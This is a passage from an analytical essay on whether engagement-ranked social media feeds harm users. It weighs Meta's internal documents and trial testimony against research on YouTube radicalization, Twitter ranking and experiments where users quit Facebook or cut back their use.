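Zuckerberg himself turned down the wider fix for reshares in April 2020. Supporters of the chosen-design account see that decision as typical of the industry and think the word "drift" excuses executives who had read the warnings and could have acted. Haugen told the US Senate in 2021 that Facebook's leaders knew how to make their products safer but put profits first. Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and a safety contractor there from 2019 to 2021, agrees. He testified that "if Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026).

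Béjar was speaking at a trial in Oakland in August 2026, in which California and three other states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. California Attorney General Rob Bonta charged in *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) that Meta had designed a dangerous product for young users, knew it was dangerous and lied about the danger. The alleged motive is advertising revenue. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) summarized the argument that Meta earns more when users scroll more and when it targets their ads better. Edelson's research on business models and feed design makes the same point.

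### The April 2020 decision

The fix concerned what Facebook staff called "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people would comment on the post or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A post could therefore reach the top of someone's feed mainly because strangers further down the chain were likely to argue about it.

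Hagey and Horwitz reported that in early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020 and was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to go further. She wrote to colleagues afterward that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad" and that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

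This evidence is unusually direct because the person with final authority heard about the harm from the team that studied it, and his company already used the remedy. The decision also looks like reverse adaptation. Facebook had adopted MSI to make its feed better for people, but two years later it would not launch an improvement that lowered MSI by much.

In Zuckerberg's defense, he may have believed that MSI measured something users valued, in which case a large fall would have hurt them as well as Facebook. The memo is also one employee's account of a meeting, and Facebook had already applied the fix to the topics where false posts probably did the most damage. But in August 2021 Facebook went further and announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive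 topics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Haugen's documents also included Instagram's research on teenage girls. News reports often said it found that 30% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. That figure, the best known from the research, covers only girls who had already reported problems with body image. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it came from 150 respondents and that Facebook had not designed the research to be nationally representative. Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that staff had made the research slides for colleagues who understood the limits of the research.

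The main weakness is that a girl's opinion about what made her feel worse is weak evidence of what actually did. The small sample matters less, since chance error in a random sample of 150 people is only about 7 percentage points either way.

An experiment can give better evidence, and Meta ran one in 2020 under the name Project Mercury. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off further work, saying internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. This worry is reasonable, because participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better. But one researcher insisted that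 the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that keeping quiet would be like the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped because the method was flawed, though a flawed method is also a reason to run a better study.

Meta knew more about how teenagers used its apps. In slides from 2019, its researchers wrote that "Teens can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to" and that teenagers talked about their use much as addicts do. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) lists these slides among the exhibits.

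Meta also tested a remedy for one source of teenage anxiety. In Project Daisy, which began in 2019, Facebook and Instagram hid a post's like count from everyone except its author. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), likes became less important to teenagers, but revenue and engagement fell. Ortutay reported in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026) that like counts were still among the features Béjar called unsafe for teenagers that year.

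### Goals for time spent

In the mid-2010s Meta set out to increase the time teenagers spent on its apps. In 2015 an employee wrote that one thing to optimize for was "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk in the middle of Chemistry". In a 2016 email, the "overall company goal" for Instagram was "teen time spent" (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). The same year, Zuckerberg wrote of increasing time on the apps by 12% over three years (Good Morning America, 2026).

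In a deposition that jurors in New Mexico watched in March 2026, Zuckerberg conceded that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" but said that Meta had focused on other metrics since about 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). He rejected the word "addictive". In Los Angeles he added that time spent is a byproduct of value, because people will use a valuable product more.

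The dates of the documents partly support Zuckerberg. Luciano-Adams (2026) noted in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* that most of the documents focused on time spent were from 2017 or 2018. However, in a 2022 performance review, Mosseri described his main goal as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Béjar also testified that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long. If so, dropping time as an official goal may have changed less than Zuckerberg implied.

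He also pointed out that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's revenue. This point is weaker than it sounds, because Meta largely valued teenagers as future adult users. A 2018 analysis found that people who joined Facebook at 11 were about four times as likely to keep coming back as those who joined at 20. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes one document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Meta doesn't allow children under 13 on its apps, and Zuckerberg said the document might refer to plans for separate services for younger children.

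### YouTube, TikTok and Snap

The public record contains less about the other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that TikTok and Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, settled the Los Angeles case, leaving Meta and YouTube to defend it.

Goodrow, who had led YouTube's switch to watch time, testified there about the goal of a billion hours a day. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," he told jurors, according to Dawn. Channels TV (2026) reported that he also said YouTube would see relentless scrolling as a failure. The billion-hour goal was a target for viewing time, though his description may be true of YouTube now. YouTube staff later worried about some of the results. In slides from 2018, they concluded that autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, might be disrupting sleep and that limiting it at night could help. In a 2021 comment on another set of slides, an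 employee asked how YouTube was measuring well-being and answered, "we're not?"

TikTok's staff were blunter in a 2021 strategy document, where they called compulsive use of the app "rampant" and described young users as having little ability to regulate themselves. ByteDance's Chinese version of the app, Douyin, had a "forced rest" feature that TikTok didn't offer in the United States, so the company knew how to build one. Snap considered letting teenagers turn off notifications during school hours or pause their accounts, but did neither.

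Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the evidence about Douyin and Snap in her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The companies had asked her to decide a Kentucky school district's case without a trial, so she had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the district. She was deciding what a jury could reasonably conclude, not making findings of fact. She had also ruled that the district could not base its claims on using algorithms to promote addictive engagement. Its lawyers therefore focused on age checks, parental controls and time limits, and the evidence in her order is much better on these than on ranking.

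### The companies' reply

Meta's main answer is that its opponents chose the documents. On its page about the lawsuits, it complains of "cherry-picked quotes", and the complaint has some merit. The title of a list by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, presents teen addiction as the industry's "top priority", but the Meta email quoted in the list gives the top priority for early 2017 as "teens", not teen addiction. The list also includes a 2018 document that linked Facebook use to lower well-being but added that the effect reversed when researchers followed people over time. A joke between employees that Instagram is a drug and "we're basically pushers" is good evidence of what they thought, but little evidence of what executives knew.

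Meta also says that it paid for safety work and launched the resulting tools. CBS News reported that by 2023 the company counted more than 30 tools for teenagers and families. Meta has since introduced accounts for teenagers with built-in protections. *‘Harvest their data and hide the truth from the public’* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) reports Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt telling the Oakland jury that much of the lawsuit came down to the government saying "we'd do it a little differently". Another Meta lawyer asked Béjar in cross-examination whether he had "solved" any of the risks he had worked on.

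These are good answers to a charge of indifference, but not to the narrower charge that Meta favored tools that reduced engagement only slightly. Béjar said that engineers had good ideas for reducing what users saw about eating disorders, but that internal review "whittled" them down until they made no difference. He called Take a Break, a reminder that Instagram introduced in 2021, "designed to fail" because users had to turn it on and could dismiss it with a tap. He compared it to an airbag that drivers have to switch on for every trip.

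The order contains evidence for this charge. Meta projected that more than 99% of teenagers on Instagram would not use its screen-time limit, and it was unwilling to turn such a limit on by default if that would hurt growth and engagement. According to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), Mosseri testified in Oakland that fewer people had used a 2021 time-management feature than he had hoped. If he had seen a projection like that one, he had little reason to expect many people to use the feature. Meta settled the next day, before Zuckerberg could testify, so the Oakland jury never ruled on the evidence.

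### Intended, foreseen and tolerated effects

The two sides often address different questions because a company can be responsible for an effect in several ways. It intends an effect if that effect is its goal or a means to its goal. It foresees an effect if it expects the effect and goes ahead for other reasons. It tolerates an effect if it learns of the effect later and keeps the system as it is, although it could change the system.

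One way to tell whether a company intended an effect is to ask whether its plan would have failed without it. Meta's 2016 plan would have failed if teenagers had spent no more time on Instagram, so Meta intended the extra time. It did not intend any resulting misery, because the plan would have succeeded even if those teenagers had felt perfectly well. Compulsive use is harder to classify, because a target for time spent includes minutes that users regret. An executive who knew that growth depended on people who couldn't stop would be using their compulsion as a means to growth. The documents described here show that staff knew about compulsive use, but not that executives set out to increase it.

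The low use of time limits was foreseen, if the order describes the projection accurately. The people in charge at first neither intended nor, as far as the documents show, foresaw the outrage that followed the 2018 change to Facebook's feed. They later tolerated it. Drift becomes choice only once someone with authority knows of the harm, has a workable remedy and declines to use it. The memo of November 2018 and the proposal of April 2019 show that researchers knew of the harm. In April 2020 Zuckerberg knew too, and the remedy was already running on part of the site. From then on, Facebook was choosing to keep the boost for everything else, though this doesn't mean that it had chosen the outrage in 2018.

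A person can also receive a warning and not believe it. Zuckerberg gave this defense for lifting a ban on some Instagram filters that changed people's appearance, saying he had seen only anecdotes and no clear evidence of harm. The defense is weaker for the reshare boost, because Facebook had already acted on its own tests.

Not knowing about a harm is sometimes no excuse, as in Winner's example of city noise. A company that doesn't measure well-being, or stops measuring it when the results are bad, has chosen not to find out about the harm, even if it didn't choose to cause it.

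Competition complicates the chosen-design account more than ignorance does. Zuckerberg testified that time spent is one of the few measures by which a company can compare itself with its rivals. A platform that gives up engagement on its own may lose users to one that doesn't. Each company can then make real choices while the industry as a whole moves in a direction that none of them chose, which is close to what Winner meant by drift. But competition is a poor excuse for the April 2020 decision, because Zuckerberg refused to accept a material loss of MSI before anyone had tested whether the wider fix would cause one.

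## The demand account and the evidence from YouTube

A platform that gives up engagement loses users to its rivals only if users prefer the more engaging feed. The demand account assumes that users have this preference and holds that they would have found much the same material without ranking. The best evidence comes from studies of political extremism on YouTube, where many people once assumed that ranking led users to material they would not otherwise have found. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

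### Supply and demand for political video

In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips (2022) proposed that the audience for far-right videos already existed and had lacked media to match its views. They thought the order of events was wrong in the theory that an algorithm built to maximize viewing time learns to show people far-right videos and so radicalizes them. In an early draft that Horta Ribeiro (2019) discussed, they called this the "Zombie Bite" theory.

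YouTube made that media cheap to supply. One person with a laptop can make an hour of video in an hour, and fans can pay the creator directly, so a small, devoted audience can fund a channel. As for demand, Munger and Phillips point to people with grievances, few social ties and a lot of free time, some of whom would never read political articles but will watch or listen for hours.

Munger and Phillips tracked 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into mainstream conservatives, the openly white nationalist "alt-right", and an "alt-lite" in between. View counts for the two more extreme groups rose until 2016 and fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though those groups were uploading more videos. View counts for the conservative channels grew or held steady. Munger and Phillips suggest that many conservatives had watched the extreme channels because no channels closer to their own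 politics were available, and left when such channels appeared.

They offer this only as a hypothesis. YouTube's demotion of such videos can't have caused the fall, which began well before the demotions started in January 2019. But recommendations could still have contributed to the earlier rise, and YouTube constantly adjusted its ranking without announcing every change. Horta Ribeiro's study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. This shows that people moved toward more extreme content, but it doesn't show why.

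### What browsing histories show

Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't show how much they change what people choose either. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of people who go to Amazon for winter gloves and click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of watch time, but their effect could be much smaller because viewers might have found some of those videos without them.

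*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right channels made up 0.17% of viewing time in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019, while the number of people who mainly watched them fell slightly after a peak in late 2016. YouTube's 2019 changes can't explain these low shares, because most of the study period came before those changes.

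If recommendations were creating this audience, its taste for the far right should be stronger on YouTube than elsewhere, and most of its far-right viewing should come directly after other YouTube videos and late in long sessions. The data didn't fit any of these predictions well. People who mainly watched far-right channels were also three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right news sites. About 36% of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video, while 41% came after a page outside YouTube. Far-right videos were no more common at the end of long sessions than at the start.

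The second result is weaker than it looks, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues counted YouTube's homepage separately, although it is also a ranked feed. With the homepage included, recommendations could have prompted 44% of views of far-right videos. But the figure for mainstream left-leaning channels is 51%, so the far right doesn't seem to have depended on recommendations more than others did. The session test could miss a change of taste over several months, since YouTube keeps track of users between visits.

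### How a counterfactual bot works

Browsing histories show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them. An ordinary bot audit has the opposite problem. A bot that clicks on whatever comes up shows what YouTube offers, but there is no real person to compare it with. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods:

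1. They took a run of 120 videos that a real person had watched, in order.
2. Four bots, each logged in to YouTube, watched the first 60. YouTube then had the same evidence about the tastes of all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three stopped imitating the person and followed simple rules. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
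4. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and subtracted a rule-following bot's score from the imitator's.

If the imitator's videos averaged 0.20 to the right and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.12 (both numbers are invented), Hosseinmardi and colleagues would call the difference of 0.08 the user's preference. A negative difference would mean that YouTube's suggestions were more partisan than the videos the person watched.

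They ran this for 125 people, 93 of whom had watched mostly far-right news channels. On average, the rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the imitators. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points on a scale where the standard deviation, the usual spread, is 0.08, so twenty such videos would widen it by at least half a standard deviation. The gap was small for centrists. In another experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

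However, the subtraction doesn't fully separate the user's preferences from the recommender's influence. The real user saw YouTube's recommendations and may have clicked on many of them, and the method counts those choices in the last 60 videos as preference. If a sidebar showed one extreme video among 29 bland ones, a bot picking at random would mostly watch bland videos. YouTube would then look like a moderating influence, even if the user chose the extreme video every time and would never have found it alone.

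The experiment is good evidence that YouTube's suggestions, when followed automatically, were not more extreme than what far-right viewers chose. It is weaker evidence about what those viewers would have watched without a recommender. The 32 centrists matter more for the zombie-bite theory, but the sample is small. Even if none of them had drifted to the right, a true rate of up to about 9% would be consistent with that result. The bots also compressed months of desktop viewing into two or three days in early 2023, so the results may not hold for phones or for YouTube before 2019.

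### Who reached extremist channels in 2020

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record the YouTube videos they watched and the recommendations beside each one between July and December 2020. Chen and colleagues used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The alternative category is broad, and its most prominent member is Joe Rogan.

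They then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

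Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. Most of the viewing came from a few people who had looked for such channels. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 85% of views of those channels came from people who subscribed to at least one. About half of the views followed a visit to another site. People who scored high for hostile sexism in a 2018 survey spent much more time on both types of channel.

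Chen and colleagues treat their rabbit-hole counts as a lower bound, partly because the last two conditions exclude subscribers. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would count in 2020 as a person who wanted it all along. The 2018 survey doesn't solve this problem, because by then YouTube had been recommending videos to these people for years. 3% of American adults is more than 7 million people, though many of them may have watched only one Joe Rogan clip.

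Together, these studies make it hard to believe that YouTube was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists, at least after 2019 and probably for some time before. They provide much less evidence about whether it radicalized a small number of viewers.

### Small averages and small minorities

Exposure to bad material is similarly concentrated on other platforms. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and concluded that critics exaggerate both how much false and extreme content people see and how far algorithms are to blame. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users received 80% of the exposures to links from dubious websites. Russian trolls' posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds, although Facebook's famous estimate was that the posts had reached up to 126 million Americans.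 David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it was "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

The review also gives a good example of demand continuing after a loss of supply. The far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but overall consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably fall, because people moved to similar sites.

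Three of the review's five authors had worked on the YouTube studies described above, so it is not an independent check on them. Other researchers disagree with its conclusion. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate and cites another commentary in Nature, which argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

Concentration is also weaker evidence for the demand account than it first appears, because a recommender that strongly affected a few susceptible people and no one else would produce an equally concentrated audience for extreme videos. If those few include people who go on to commit violence, the harm could be serious even though the average effect is tiny. Budak and colleagues accept this last point, and want platforms to measure and be accountable for exposure among the heaviest consumers. They also expect more false and extreme content outside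 the United States and Western Europe, where platforms spend less on moderation and researchers have much less data.

### Polarization among people who were rarely online

Supporters of the demand account can also point to people the feeds hardly reached. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combines eight measures of polarization among American adults into an index. Between 1996 and 2016 (Brown University, 2017), the index rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although the older group used the internet and social media much less. Seven of the eight individual measures also rose more among the older group. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, by the same economists, found that Donald Trump, if anything, outperformed the Republican trend among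 the groups least active online.

This is a problem for the view that the internet is the main cause of American polarization. But people who never open Facebook still watch politicians and news outlets that compete on it. If a feed makes those politicians harsher, as the Polish party's staff said Facebook's did, people offline see the harsher politics too. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Boxell and colleagues wrote that such spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause.

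A smaller contribution is still quite possible. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that, in the causal studies it covered, both social media use and internet use increased political polarization in established democracies. Neither line of research isolates the effect of ranking, since people encounter much more online than ranked feeds. Boxell's data also end before Facebook's 2018 change.

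### Earlier panics about new media

If feeds have had so little effect, the demand account needs to explain why so many people are sure that they had a large one. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) offers one explanation, which is that new technologies repeatedly cause panics. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and helped bring about laws restricting them. Similar panics followed over television and then video games.

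Orben describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory they can carry over from the last technology. Before they can agree on anything useful, a newer technology arrives and the public becomes alarmed about that instead.

The history is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence, but not a reason to think that feeds are harmless. *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler's study of why these worries recur, states explicitly that it makes no claim about whether any particular technology does harm. By Orben's account, the worries about radio and comics ended because people found something newer to worry about, not because research had answered them. She also cites David Collingridge's argument that by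 the time a technology's bad effects are clear, control has become difficult, expensive and slow, which is very close to Winner's barndoor closure.

### What would count against the demand account

The hardest objection is that past feeds may have shaped today's demand. Budak and colleagues concede that feedback loops make it difficult to tell which of an audience's preferences an algorithm has shaped. Creators are also part of the loop. In *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024), Munger makes audience measurement the key mechanism of his supply-and-demand framework. Creators learn what their audience wants from likes and view counts, but these metrics reflect what people wanted among the videos YouTube had shown them.

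The demand account also doesn't easily explain the effects of Facebook's 2018 change. Publishers' traffic shifted within months, and their readers' tastes are unlikely to have changed that quickly. The YouTube findings also don't carry over easily to TikTok, because the main evidence of demand in Chen's study is subscriptions and outside links, and TikTok's feed can work without either.

A long experiment could provide evidence against the demand account. Researchers would give some new users a feed ranked by engagement and others a feed that ignores it, then switch both groups to the same plain feed after a year. If the first group then searched for and subscribed to more extreme channels than the second, on YouTube and elsewhere, ranking would have created some of the demand it appeared to serve. Demotions offer an easier test. If the demand account is right, people who lose recommendations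 for extreme videos should find most of them again by other routes, as Parler's users did. A large and lasting fall in total viewing of these videos across sites would mean that many viewers had been watching mainly because the videos were recommended to them.

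## Do engagement-ranked feeds give people what they want?

The demand account treats what people watch as evidence of what they want. Economists call this revealed preference, and it is a sensible way to interpret most purchases. It is less reliable for things people do on impulse. A party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to explain how a company that only wants to please its users could make them worse off.

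### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post, and if the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
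- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants to see more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", from a British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and gains v − W from each. Then it has had enough, but the user can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives

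posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the company can change only how moreish its posts are.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self (p) | Posts per visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would be worth −9 to the user, so the user stays away. A company that maximized time would stop just before that, at 20 posts per visit, where a visit is worth 0. Its engineers would see engagement rise with every change until people suddenly deleted their accounts.

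Moreish posts are not always bad for users. Suppose v also rises with p, from 2 towards 3, because the posts that hook people are also more enjoyable. The best visit for the user then has about 12 posts and is worth 14.7. But maximizing time still leads to a visit worth nothing, now with about 30 posts.

Good and bad changes can look the same in the company's data. In the first example, when p rose to 0.8, visits grew from 10 posts to 14 and their value fell from 10 to 6. If p stayed at 0 and the posts held the reflective self's interest for longer, visits would also grow to 14 posts, but their value would rise to 14. An A/B test that measured only the length of visits would show the same gain for both changes.

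This supports the drift account, because in the model the harm can arise without anyone being greedy or knowing about the damage. However, the model doesn't show how moreish real feeds are. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the right ones, but someone who means to read about tax policy and watches football clips instead hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The model may also be too optimistic in assuming that users know the average value of a visit and quit when it is negative.

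### What Twitter users thought of their tweets

To find out whether people want what their feeds show them, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the first ten from the person's chronological feed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, and one of the questions was whether they wanted to see tweets like that one.

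The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed in standard deviations (SD).

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the engagement feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.75 SD. If anger followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the engagement feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological feed. The engagement feed's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

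Milli and colleagues found that the engagement feed left readers slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since companies test their rankings partly on whether people come back.

The result slightly favors the demand account for tweets in general, because users preferred what the ranking chose. It goes against that account for political tweets, because users liked the ranking's choices less than a plain list of the latest ones, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking.

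This study provides direct evidence about ranking because each participant rated tweets from both feeds. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reordering, because only the engagement feed could include tweets from accounts the participant didn't follow. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. Some may have said they disliked angry tweets because that seemed the more acceptable answer.

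### The echo-chamber risk

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed.

But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers saw fewer tweets from the other side. People's considered preferences can be just as partisan as their impulsive ones, so ranking by stated preference could create an echo chamber, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

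The simulation may exaggerate this risk. It had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that preferred less hostile tweets when a user had rated several equally, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) gives another reason for optimism. In the study, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 built news feeds for an imaginary person. They tried to make the feeds accurate and diverse, and considered them more satisfying than a feed that maximized engagement. But the study included only people who had already shown a gap between what they engaged with and what they said they wanted. People may also choose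 more balanced news for someone else than for themselves.

A feed that users rate highly for an afternoon might not make them any happier over several months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or applied one of five new rankings. Some used bridging-based ranking, which favors content valued by people on both sides of a divide, and another added news from reliable sources.

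Averaged over the five rankings, well-being did not change and people reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These results are evidence against the idea that almost any change from engagement ranking would make users happier. They are weaker evidence about stated preferences, because Stray and colleagues chose most of the rankings to reduce hostility between parties, and none relied on asking users what they wanted to see. The extension also worked only on computers, so people still got the usual feed on their phones.

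### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Most experiments on whether people want social media have changed how much people use it, not how its feeds are ranked. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a random group of users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online, more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They also knew less about the news. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment they used Facebook less and put a lower price on it, which suggests that some of them had overestimated its value to them.

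A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. All of them had agreed to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. A random 27% stayed off for six weeks and the rest for one, so both groups had experienced deactivation.

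The extra five weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. Both effects are smaller than that of the average psychological treatment, which improves emotional state by about 0.27 SD. The Instagram result could also be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant once Allcott and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

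Participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram experiment was therefore closer to a comparison between Instagram and other apps, probably including some with ranked feeds, than to a test of life without feeds. Neither experiment can isolate the effect of ranking, because people who left lost their friends' posts as well as the ranking.

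### Habit and self-control

People can be glad that an app exists and still use it more than they want to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured this overuse. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, Allcott and colleagues paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than everyone else, because cutting back had made it easier to keep using them less.

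To test for self-control problems, researchers let another random group set daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Limits were optional, and 89% of the group set at least one. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. People who trusted themselves to stop when they wanted to would have had no reason to pay for it.

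This take-up is far higher than Meta projected for Instagram's time limit among teenagers. The participants were adults who had volunteered for a study, which may explain part of the gap, but the setup probably mattered too. Allcott and colleagues guided people through choosing a limit that matched the amount of use they considered ideal, and they expect that just offering the feature would have had less effect.

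Allcott and colleagues combine the two tests in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. These problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated their future use, which casts doubt on the two-selves model's assumption that people know what they give up by visiting.

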